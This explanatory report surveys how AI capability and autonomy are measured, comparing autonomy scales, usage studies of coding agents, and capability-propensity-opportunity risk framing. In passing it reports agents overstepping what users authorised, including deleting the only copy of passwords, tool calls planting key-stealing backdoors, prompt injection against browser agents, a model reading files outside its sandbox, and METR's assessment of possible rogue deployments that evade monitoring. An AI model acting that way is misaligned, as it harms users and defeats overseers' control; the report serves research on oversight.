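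Even then, four of the ten runs found the same four axes but put the human groups, and 18 older or smaller models, at different levels of agentic ability. The legacy axis may be mostly an effect of age, since the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results from models released after mid-2024.

### ADeLe's demand scales

The ADeLe Team objects to extracting factors from scores at all. Factor analysis can find only abilities that vary among the models in the sample. If every current model can write a convincing phishing email, that ability explains none of the differences between them and never appears as a factor, however dangerous it is. An ability that no model has yet is missed for the same reason. The factors can also change whenever new models join the sample.

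Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore chose the scales in advance in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their system, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, fields of knowledge, and other features of a task such as how common it is on the internet. A language model follows written rules to rate every test question from 0 to 5 on each scale. In an example from Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, a simple maths question might rate 1 for formal knowledge, and one that requires advanced expertise could rate 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

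The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and used the ratings to predict which ones each of 15 models would get right. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 88% of the time. Microsoft calls this figure accuracy. It fell only to 85% on kinds of task left out of the method's training data. The lowest result for any model on unfamiliar tasks was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

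These results are strong, but they concern which questions a given model will get right, while the factor analyses concern how models differ from one another. The results show that tasks vary in several ways, but models might still differ mainly in one way. If every model were better at reasoning than at attention by the same margin, all 18 scales could help to predict each model's mistakes, and a single number would still rank the models.

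The factors that raised the scores are better evidence that the abilities are separate. Microsoft reports that knowledge depended heavily on a model's size and training, whereas models trained to reason at length gained most in logic, learning and abstraction, and social understanding. A developer can evidently improve some abilities more than others. But the original test is text-only and doesn't cover work with tools, so it can't show whether skill at long agentic tasks varies independently of the other abilities.

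### The deep and contingent explanations

A general factor is a pattern in scores that may or may not have a single cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, and companies pay to improve all the abilities at once.

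Benchmark tables look much the same whether the deep or the contingent explanation is right, but future progress would differ. If the deep explanation is right, progress in one field will carry over to fields that nobody has trained for. Under the contingent one, every improvement requires investment, so broad progress will last only as long as the investment does.

The deep and contingent worlds also differ in how well a general score indicates danger. In the deep world, a rise in the index is a warning about every skill, including ones nobody has thought to test. It would be difficult to build a model that was excellent at biology research but useless for designing pathogens. In the contingent world, someone could train a model in a dangerous skill while its general score hardly moved. A developer could also leave such a skill out and keep most of the model's other abilities. Testers would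 have to measure each dangerous skill directly.

Epoch AI takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, but not decisive, because companies might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

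A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no model had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports two results that come close to such a test. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, and they write software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that skills carry over at least partly to unfamiliar tasks.

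Models' ability to learn from experience may not have improved along with their other abilities. Epoch AI also had models play a long strategic board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, they played decently from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice. If learning from experience needs its own training, a rising general score won't show when models acquire it.

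## Scales of autonomy

Benchmark scores don't show how much a system does without human involvement, so researchers rate autonomy on scales modeled on older ones for automated machines. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer control. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a car industry standard, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

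### From tool to agent

Morris and colleagues pair their Levels of AGI matrix with six levels of autonomy. Each level describes how a person and an AI system divide the work, and each brings new risks.

| Level | Who does what | Example | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
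| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents | Excessive trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals | Training with a chess program | Treating AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing research on protein folding | Mass job losses; widespread ennui; a decline in human exceptionalism |
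| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Misalignment; concentration of power |

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose lower ones. Morris and colleagues expect Level 5 to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or better. Even then, an examiner might want Level 0 for a driving test, for example.

Most of the risks in the table are systemic, meaning they depend on how widely people use a system as well as on its autonomy. A Level 2 recommender system with a billion users could radicalise far more people than another with a thousand.

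Morris and colleagues list misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend, as a risk of Level 5. But their definition of Level 5 assumes an aligned system, one that needs no continuous oversight and consults people when it should. Strictly speaking, a misaligned system that people had left to run alone wouldn't qualify for Level 5, even though such a system is the main worry about loss of control.

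### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the user's role instead of the AI's. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they treat it as separate from capability. To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent handling the same request five times with the same tools. The user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

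| Level and user's role | What the user does | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1: Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The user finds reports and data; the agent suggests searches and summarises |
| L2: Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the plan, leaves the reading to the agent and analyses the data |
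| L3: Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | The user comments on the findings and asks for changes |
| L4: Approver | Steps in only to remove obstacles or approve consequential actions | The user supplies passwords and confirms the format |
| L5: Observer | Watches the activity logs and can only shut the agent down | The agent delivers a finished report |

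These labels are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues, who use "consultant" for the AI's role at Level 2. On this scale, it is the user's role at L3.

Approval protects people only if the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve actions without much thought, and about misaligned agents that might exploit this. If a manager clicks "yes" every time, the agent is still classified as L4 although nobody is checking it. Likewise, under the driving standard, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, because ISO/SAE assign roles according to a system's design and not what people actually do.

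Feng and colleagues define the user as anyone or anything that makes the initial request, including another AI agent. If a chatbot gives a medical agent a task and the agent constantly consults the chatbot, the agent could have a low level of autonomy without any human seeing the exchange. Anyone who uses these levels to judge human oversight has to check whether the user is a person.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". Testers choose a pass mark and let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the mark, it is L5. If it doesn't, a user helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes. With a pass mark of 80%, an agent that scores 85% alone would be L5, while one that scores 60% alone and 82% with approvals would be L4.

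This procedure partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A careless agent that never asks permission and gets 60% of its tasks right would fail the first round and could receive a lower level than a competent agent that behaves just as independently.

### Inspecting an agent's code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the software around a model without running it. This is cheaper than testing a live agent, and the agent can't do any damage. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and on ten applications that use it. Three researchers rated each application on five attributes. The last column below shows how many applications they placed at the lower, middle and higher levels of autonomy.

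| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Sealed container | Internet and the host computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration (how the agents in a system interact) | Fixed sequence | Flexible but finite | No limit | 2 / 5 / 3 |
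| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

Actions and environment determine how much impact an agent can have, while the other three attributes concern oversight. Many of the ratings come from particular lines of code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three levels of human involvement.

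The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is how often the raters agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a score of 0.30 means the raters agreed 65% of the time. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes an agent's possible actions hard to identify. That is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because an agent's possible actions largely determine how much damage it can do.

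The settings can also mislead. An agent set to "always" consult a person may continue after a delay if the developer has supplied an automatic reply. It may also direct other agents that never consult anyone. Even accurate information can be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

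Code inspection leaves out the model, so a developer could replace a weak model with a strong one without changing any of the five ratings. The ratings are therefore less likely to duplicate a capability score, but they also can't show whether a particular model is safe to use with those permissions.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler uses AutoGen to build an agent that pays its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent checks it against the order and pays it through a preset connection to the bank. It pays anything up to $10,000 by itself and asks the finance manager to approve larger sums. It runs in a sealed container, can take only a limited number of steps and keeps logs.

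This agent is closest to Level 4 on the scale of Morris and colleagues, because it leads the work and the manager performs a subtask. There is also a case for Level 1, because paying invoices is a routine part of running a business. Morris and colleagues associate Level 4 with Expert AGI, or at least Exceptional Narrow AI, but a fairly simple program could do this job. Feng and colleagues would put the agent at L4, with the manager as approver. Under a code inspection, it would probably score in the middle on all five attributes.

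The three schemes respond differently when the wholesaler changes the agent.

| Change | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Cihon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 4 | L4 | Middle on all five attributes |
| The manager must approve every payment | Level 4 | L4 | Human in the loop falls to lower |
| No payment needs approval, and the manager can only watch or shut the agent down | Level 5, arguably | L5 | Human in the loop rises to higher |
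| The agent can write and run its own code | Level 4 | L4 | Actions rises to higher |
| The bank balance rises from $20,000 to $20 million | Level 4 | L4 | No change |

Only code inspection captures the agent's new freedom to run code, which might let it do things nobody at the company planned for. None of the schemes captures the larger bank balance, although the agent could now lose up to a thousand times as much money.

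### Four meanings of autonomy

The schemes disagree partly because "autonomy" can refer to four different things:

- **Freedom from approval** is how much a system may do before someone has to agree.
- **Ability to work unaided** is how much it can finish without help.
- **Authority over resources** is what money, data, accounts and machines it can use.
- **Choosing its own goals** means setting objectives instead of only pursuing the ones people give it.

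A standing order at a bank makes its payments without further approval and has some authority over money, but it can't handle anything unexpected. A very capable model with no tools might be able to plan a complicated project unaided but have no authority to carry it out.

| Meaning | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Cihon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from approval | Partly, through who leads the work | Yes, through the user's role | Yes, through human involvement |
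| Ability to work unaided | Partly, through the capability each level needs | Yes, in the assisted evaluation | No |
| Authority over resources | No | No | Partly, through actions and environment |
| Choosing its own goals | Only where person and AI coordinate goals | No | No |

Other scales measure one of these properties more directly. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) examines how existing definitions describe agents. Lassiter and Bent describe the OECD's four levels of "action autonomy", in which a system may only make recommendations, act with a person's approval, act unless a person stops it, or act without any human involvement. This scale measures little besides freedom from approval. The invoice agent would be at two levels at once, since it needs approval for large payments but not for small ones.

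The ability to work unaided overlaps with task length. Cihon and colleagues' overview of autonomy scales includes one based on METR's tasks, which runs from jobs that take people a few minutes to jobs that take weeks or months. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale also comes closer to measuring this ability, because it rates how many tasks a system can perform without oversight.

Feng and colleagues deliberately leave tools out of their autonomy scale and treat them as part of "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision, so it would have high autonomy and low agency. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD instead uses "agency" for the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. By that definition, a thermostat can have autonomy without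 agency.

Lassiter and Bent describe a separate "volition" scale, which comes closer to measuring whether a system chooses its own goals. It runs from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity in different settings. But a system can reach level 3 by independently launching plans with several steps. An invoice agent might do that to track down a missing order while still pursuing the goal its employer gave it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a system has its own goals.

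Different meanings of autonomy matter for different harms. A fraudster who sends the wholesaler fake invoices for $9,900 can exploit the agent's access to the bank account and its ability to act without approval. Whether the agent can choose its own goals makes no difference to that fraud, but it could matter a great deal for loss of control.

### Problems in rating real agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most agents covered a range of levels. Chat assistants were usually L1–L3 and browser agents L4–L5. Platforms for building business agents were L1–L2 while a person designed the agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3–L5.

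An agent's level can also change within a session. ChatGPT Agent might answer a question at L1 and then act on websites at L4, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. The driving standard handles a similar problem by rating the feature in use rather than the whole car. A developer could likewise rate ordinary chat and web actions separately, though this is harder if the system decides when to switch between them.

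Feng and colleagues propose certifying the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. An independent body would issue the certificates, and a developer would have to renew them after changing the tools or the environment. Knowing this maximum would help with planning for the worst case. But it would reveal little about typical use, since people may use a product certified up to L5 mostly at L1.

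The levels also aren't equal steps. Suppose the wholesaler receives 980 invoices a month that average $500 and 20 large ones that average $50,000. If the manager goes from approving every payment to approving only the large ones, the agent stays at L4, and 98% of payments go unchecked, but they account for only 33% of the money. If the manager then stops approving the large ones too, the agent moves to L5 and the other 67% of the money also goes unchecked. But a change of level may barely affect the risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as an L5 agent that can do so alone. Averaging levels, or assuming that L4 is twice as dangerous as L2, therefore makes little sense.

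In the index, Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents had documented weaknesses to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant malicious instructions for an agent to follow. These agents have unusually high autonomy, but they also read web pages written by strangers, and with so few cases we can't tell how much of the problem comes from autonomy.

The user-role scale has no level for an agent that nobody can stop. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch even at L5. Yet among the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found four that could run by themselves but had no documented way to be stopped. The controls may exist without appearing in public documents. If they don't exist, an L5 rating would overstate the user's control.

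## Whether autonomy belongs to the model or to its deployment

Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, yet the agents' autonomy ranges from L1 to L5. This suggests that autonomy depends less on the model than on how people set it up. Whether this is right matters to anyone rating a model's autonomy before release, because much of the setup happens afterwards.

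### The argument from design

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy. Their case has three steps:

1. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which its developer designs it to work without its user's involvement.
2. A developer can change how much the agent involves its user while keeping the same model, tools and environment.
3. A level of autonomy therefore describes a configuration, and one model can operate at any level.

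Their example of the report on generative AI and the American economy supports the second step. All five versions of the agent use the same model, web browser, code tools and document editor. They differ, for instance, in what the agent does when it can't open an article. At L2 it tells the user, who may decide to skip the article. At L4 it asks for a password if the site has a login screen, and otherwise ignores the article. At L5 it has no way to ask, so it keeps trying or finds another approach.

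The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the first step, which defines autonomy as a matter of design. Under that definition, autonomy can't be a property of the model. Someone who uses "autonomy" for the ability to finish a job unaided can accept the second step and still reject the conclusion. The L1 and L5 agents are equally able to write the report alone, but the L1 agent leaves the planning to its user.

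Still, the argument does show that an agent's independence in use may not match its capability. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a weaker one may run unsupervised on simple tasks. This is a problem for current tests because, according to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

A company can also change the autonomy of a product that is already on sale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, in new sessions on several plans, an automated check would review actions instead. The same models could work for longer without a person's approval. The old approvals had often been a formality, since users accepted 97% of the requests. As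 of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how much independence people actually give agents, using data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Claude Code sessions show a piece of work from start to finish, but only in one product. The API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could only examine isolated tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message.

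A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, peaking in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

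Turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that if capability alone determined autonomy, turns should have lengthened suddenly with each new model. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This is plausible, but the smoothness is fairly weak evidence for it. The figures are seven-day averages, and if people take several weeks to switch to a new model, even a sudden gain in capability will show up gradually.

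Turn length is also only a rough measure of autonomy, because it depends partly on how fast the model generates text. A fast mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as quickly as the ordinary version. If a typical 45-second turn consisted entirely of text generation, the fast mode would cut it to 18 seconds without making the user any more involved.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.5 had a METR time horizon of nearly five hours, while only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. But a time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, so the comparison doesn't establish a gap, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. Its other evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest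 tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This shows that people can intervene less and still get good results, but better models may have made that possible.

The study's comparison of new and experienced users is better evidence that users shape autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic infers that people stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

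A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A prompt from a novice at the task set off about 5 actions, and one from an expert about 12. After adjusting for the kind of work, the model family and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% to the number of actions, or about 41% from the bottom of the scale to the top. Users of similar models therefore still differed, though by much less than the raw gap.

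The model also affects how much autonomy it has, because it can stop and ask the user. In the Anthropic study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

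*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. The two studies agree better about long turns. In *SWE-chat*, about one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. The studies cover different users and periods, which may explain why they disagree about clarifying questions. We can't yet assume that Claude limits its own autonomy more than its users do.

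### Autonomy and risk in a million tool calls

Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from the public API for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one means it was acting independently. Risk scores range from no consequences to substantial harm if the action goes wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores in each group.

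| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the health of a computer system | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An agent that monitors servers may run unattended all night, but it can't do much damage if it only reports what it finds. An agent that moves sodium on explicit instructions has little autonomy, but a mistake could start a fire. Autonomy is therefore a poor measure of the stakes. These two kinds of agent come from the extremes, though, so they don't show how closely scores for autonomy and stakes are related across ordinary uses.

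Few groups of tool calls scored high on both risk and autonomy. The backdoors are an exception, but Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests. It estimates that 80% of the tool calls had some kind of safeguard, that a person was involved in 73%, and that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. People were involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

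These numbers call for caution for several reasons. Claude scored the actions of agents built on Claude, using its general judgement instead of fixed criteria, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also can't tell whether an action was simulated or whether someone reviewed it later. All the data come from one company, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering. Finally, the risk scores estimate what could go wrong and don't record actual harm.

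### The model's contribution

One argument for treating autonomy as a property of the model is that the model's capability limits how much autonomy an agent can keep in practice. Suppose the wholesaler's agent from the previous section runs on a weak model that misreads one invoice in ten. The owner could let it pay all 1,000 invoices a month without approval, but it would get about 100 payments wrong, and the owner would probably require approval again within weeks. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, an agent is reliable only if its power to act stays within what its model can handle alone.

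People can give an AI system more autonomy than its capability makes useful. A careless owner might leave a weak agent running even though it fails to pay suppliers, so a low capability score does not rule out harm.

Training also affects when a model stops to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for asking good questions at the right time, and reports that it improved task success while shortening conversations. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores each question by how much the user's reply helps:

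$$\text{reward}=\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with the reply})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without the reply})}.$$

A second model, which doesn't change during training, supplies the probabilities used to calculate the reward. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero. Habits learned this way are in the trained model's weights, so they carry over to every product that uses it, although a product's instructions may weaken them.

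Running the same models in several products shows the influence of both the model and its deployment. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often they did something the user hadn't authorised. One agent deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish. The count measures overstepping rather than autonomy, but an agent that asks before a doubtful action has fewer chances to overstep. OpenHands stops to ask whether to continue, while the other three products are more permissive.

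| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The product made more difference than the model. Sonnet overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, a gap of 26.6 percentage points, while the largest gap between models within one product was 15.9 points. Sonnet was also the worst of the three models in Claude Code but the best in Codex CLI, so no single number describes its tendency to overstep. The products differ in other ways besides asking, so we can't attribute the whole gap to asking. OpenHands didn't seem to finish less work as a result of overstepping less. It completed 74.8% of tasks, the highest share of the four products, though its figures leave out runs that timed out.

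The user's wording can matter too. When Qu and colleagues removed a passage that spelled out what the user had authorised from a smaller set of 76 scenarios, overstepping by GLM-4.6 in Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%. In the larger and more varied set, the effect was 2.6 percentage points.

The model view matters more when weights are released. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can connect the model to new tools, remove every request for approval and retrain it to ask fewer questions. The developer can recommend L2 but can't enforce it. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' position, since people are still changing autonomy by changing the configuration. But a safety assessment of such a model has to consider the most permissive configuration someone could plausibly build, which depends heavily on what the model can do.

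### Separate ratings for capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues work at ExxonMobil, which needs to decide how much its agents may do. Their paper, *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), proposes giving each agent two ratings. The first, from C1 to C5, describes what the system is technically able to do. The second, from A1 to A5, describes what the company allows it to do.

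| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns results when called | Does one bounded task each time a person calls on it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Gives advice, and people carry it out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define | Carries out workflows under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | Pursues goals within set limits, with no approval of individual steps |
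| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions within company policy, without human intervention |

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits its permission level, so a system at capability level C4 can have at most permission level A4. They then assess the risk and lower the permission level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

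Zheng and colleagues describe two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. A single rating would hide these decisions, and the company would have to reassess the technology whenever it wanted to change a permission.

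The first system also shows that even capability depends on more than the model. Each of its component agents is C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. A developer who tested only the components would rate the system too low.

The ceiling on autonomy is less convincing. A bank's standing order can safely make the same payment every month without anyone's involvement, but it has so little capability that the ceiling would limit it to A1, the level at which agents act only when a person calls on them. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to fit with a fixed ceiling for each level. Their two cases illustrate the method but include no figures on whether it prevents harm.

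A permission rating is also reliable only to the extent that the permissions are enforced. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that telling an agent its role doesn't create an enforceable limit. A research agent with the right tools may be able to send an order to a stockbroker even if its instructions forbid trading. The control therefore has to operate at the point where the order would be sent, rather than rely on the model to stay within its role.

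### What a rating before release can cover

The four meanings of autonomy from the previous section depend to different degrees on the model and on its deployment, and a developer can test only some of them before release.

| Meaning | What mainly determines it | What a developer can test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from approval | Deployment | How often the model asks when nothing forces it to |
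| Ability to work unaided | Model, with help from its tools and software | How much it completes alone with a given set of tools |
| Authority over resources | Deployment | How it uses the access that testers give it |
| Choosing its own goals | Probably the model's training, though instructions can encourage or discourage it | Whether it departs from its assigned goal in the situations tested |

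A developer therefore can't honestly give a model a single level of autonomy. For the model behind the wholesaler's agent, the developer could report how many invoices it handles correctly without help and how often it questions a suspicious one. Testers should repeat these measurements in several products, including one that requires no approvals, because Qu and colleagues' results show how much the measurements can vary. Only the wholesaler can report the agent's $10,000 limit for payments it makes by itself and the amount of money in the account.

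The company that builds a product can better rate its autonomy, but few companies publish the evidence. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than just its underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they studied. A product's rating can also go out of date without any change to the model. An assessor who rated Claude Code in July 2026 on the assumption that users approved each action by default would have had to rate it again in August because the default had changed.

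## Capability, propensity and opportunity as factors of risk

Zheng and colleagues rate what an agent can do and what its company lets it do, but neither rating covers whether the agent would misuse its freedom. An agent that pays invoices might have the ability and the opportunity to steal from the account, yet never try. Many researchers therefore split the risk from an AI system into capability (what it can do), propensity (what it tends to do) and opportunity (what its surroundings let it do).

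*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real deployment. These definitions are less clear when applied to awkward cases.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a model has the capability to write working ransomware but hasn't done so in a year of use. That is only weak evidence of a low propensity, because perhaps nobody asked it to. If it had refused thousands of requests for ransomware, the evidence would be much stronger, at least for requests of that kind.

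Suppose an agent tries to send a file of passwords to an outside address and fails. If it mistyped the address, it lacked capability. If a firewall blocked the message, it lacked opportunity. A count of harmful incidents would miss the attempt in both cases. The reason for the failure matters because the next model may not mistype the address, while the firewall will keep working until someone removes it or a system finds a way round it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to report worrying behaviour of this kind even when it does no serious damage.

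They don't count plain mistakes as misbehaviour, for example when a model writes faulty code because the task is too hard. That makes sense for a study of motives, but it leaves out many accidents. An agent that carelessly deletes a database has no motive to do harm, but its tendency to be careless is still a propensity. "Propensity" is therefore a broader and more useful term than "motive".

Finally, suppose a model has the capability and propensity to attack a power grid but runs on a computer with no network connection. It lacks only the opportunity, and someone could connect it to the internet tomorrow. By the Playbook's definition it might seem to lack the propensity too, since it never displays the behaviour in deployment. It is safer to define propensity as how often a system would act if it had both the ability and the chance. Testers can also be wrong that a system has no access.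 Those who put Mythos 5.1 in a sandbox presumably thought it couldn't read the files outside.

### From means, motive and opportunity

Detectives traditionally ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime, and security staff ask much the same about employees who might betray their employer. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Britain's National Protective Security Authority treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behaviour.

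AI researchers began with two of the factors, capability and propensity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, paired tests for dangerous capabilities with tests of whether a model tends to use them for harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described loss of control as requiring a system that can undermine human control and that uses this capability, either because someone designed it to or because of a technical fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* added a third requirement, a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The system may already have the necessary access or be able to gain it. Some researchers still use two factors. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether AI systems seek power, describes loss of control as requiring strong capabilities and a propensity to use them.

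METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied all three factors to the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. This finding is more informative than a single risk score because it identifies what limited the risk. It is also slightly alarming, because Delaney and colleagues consider a lack of means the safety argument most likely to weaken as models improve.

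Authors divide risk into factors differently, however. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces opportunity with skill at evading monitoring.

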